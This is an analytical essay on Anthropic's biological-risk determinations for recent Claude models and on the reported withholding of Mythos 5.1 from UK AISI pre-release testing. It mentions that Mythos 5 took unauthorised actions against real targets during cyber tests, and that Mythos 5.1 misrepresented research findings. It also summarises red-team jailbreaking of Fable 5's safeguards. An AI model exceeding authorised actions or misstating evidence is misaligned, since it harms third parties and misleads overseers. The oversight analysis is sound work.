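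Anthropic described Opus 5 in July as no more capable overall than Fable 5, and it gave Opus 5 narrower biological safeguards. Its later measurements make this choice seem less obvious. On a general capability index that Anthropic recalculated in September, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic also called Opus 5 its previous best model on a test of designing RNA sequences. An institute that tested both models on biology could have checked whether they needed different safeguards.

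Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still had the weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5. Reviewers also found that it sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research and that it made plans that ignored limits such as the available laboratory space. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists' median rating of its help was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Two chemists rated it level with Mythos 5, while a third gave it 0.

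Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The result was a little more reassuring than June's, though with so few teams the change could easily be due to chance.

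An independent tester might have been able to address another weakness in the September evidence. Experts had mostly put their questions to an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. That version's failings were Anthropic's main reason for placing the model below CB-2, but Anthropic suspected that they were somewhat worse than the final model's. It saw similar failings in the final model, and said that the difference between the two versions modestly reduced its confidence.

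Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design, which had run the crop exercise, among the external evaluators. It does not make clear whether a government institute was also involved.

Anthropic's *Announcements* lists a newer pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that the biological safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The article does not give the CB-1 or CB-2 determination or mention UK AISI.

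### The release that UK AISI reportedly could not test

In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before launch. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claims only that it was the first such omission for an Anthropic model. The word "major" matters because the public record does not show that UK AISI tested every smaller Claude model.

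The account depends on one newspaper's sources. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes them as people familiar with the matter, and TNW said it had not verified the report. Anthropic's documents are consistent with the report, since four headings in the June card's table of contents mention UK AISI and none in the September card's do.

The Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Its statement neither confirmed nor denied the report about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not replied to ITPro when the article appeared, and TNW wrote that the company had given no public explanation.

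The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did receive the model. The coverage does not name them, so it does not confirm that CAISI was one. CAISI would be an obvious candidate, particularly as ITPro reports that Anthropic had offered the US government expanded early access to resolve the export-control dispute.

The best-documented American tester is METR, a private organisation. Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, and said it was not verifying whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. Its work could not have replaced a British assessment of biological weapons risk.

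UK officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Ticong reports that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which would fit a policy of keeping the model in the US. But Anthropic had placed a similar restriction on Mythos 5 after a US government review, and UK AISI could still test that model. The EU's cybersecurity agency also began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, according to TNW, but did not have Mythos 5.1.

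Security may have been another reason. UK AISI cyber tests led to 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour was partly to blame and paused some external cyber evaluations, so it might have been reluctant to send the institute a more capable model within weeks. Anthropic has not given this as the reason, and it would explain a delay to cyber testing better than a decision to withhold the model from all testing.

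When Ticong wrote on 10 September, neither side had disclosed whether UK AISI would receive the model later, and neither appears to have done so since. TNW suggested that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether the episode was an exception. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and the 5.2 models, but there is no clear public account of UK AISI's access to any of them.

UK AISI could presumably study Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, once it was public. This would be a poor substitute for biology tests of Mythos 5.1, because Opus 5 answers instead when Fable 5.1's biological safeguards trigger, so the institute would often be measuring Opus 5.

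### Whether UK input was necessary

If the Financial Times is right, Anthropic made a full biological and chemical determination for Mythos 5.1 without UK testing of that model. This one case would show that Anthropic did not need UK access to make such a determination, which its policy also suggests.

Comparing June with September does little to show whether UK testing influenced these determinations, because Anthropic did not credit UK AISI with any biological finding in either month. If the institute had tested only cyber capability, safeguards and behaviour, neither determination used British biological evidence, and losing access could not have changed the biological part of the process. The comparison is informative about biology only if UK AISI privately gave Anthropic biological findings on Mythos 5.

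In that case, the findings might still have influenced the September decision. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 largely by whether it had overcome its predecessor's weaknesses. Anything UK AISI had said about those weaknesses would have remained relevant, because the new model was only modestly more capable.

American testing or private advice could also have filled the gap. CAISI had tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on biology, so Anthropic had at least one other government source with relevant experience. How well CAISI could replace UK AISI is uncertain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by TNW, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity.

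Reaching the same answer without UK AISI also doesn't show that the answer was right. The institute might have found a CB-2 ability that Anthropic's tests missed, and the public record would not show it. Both the June and September judgments were uncertain, and Mythos 5 was close to the threshold, so a good outside test was more likely to change these decisions than it was in 2025, when Anthropic had already chosen the stronger protections for Opus 4.

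UK AISI's work on safeguards gives some idea of what Anthropic lost. In June, its testers needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer individual questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of an attack. A public contest with about 100,000 attempts on very similar safeguards had produced no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks. The contest set harder tasks, and UK AISI warned against using its results to measure relative robustness, but UK AISI had still found a weakness worth knowing about before release.

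Anthropic relied on private testers for the equivalent work on Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking the cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI might or might not have found one.

The table provides less evidence than the number of releases suggests. Anthropic made one difficult judgment in June, then compared later models with those it had already assessed. If the June judgment was wrong, the later ones could all contain the same error, so their agreement adds little support.

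Comparing the June and September releases cannot isolate the effect of British access, because much else changed between them. Anthropic had a new model, revised one of its virology tests and used fewer teams in the crop exercise. It reported no new results from a trial like the one in which five teams had planned an attack. The US government had also imposed and lifted export controls, and UK AISI had had a serious testing incident.

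In its review of the Mythos 5.1 determination, MCNAIR also urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic could show whether such assessments affected its decision by recording a provisional determination before it opened an institute's results, then publishing whether the determination changed. It could do this without disclosing the biological details.
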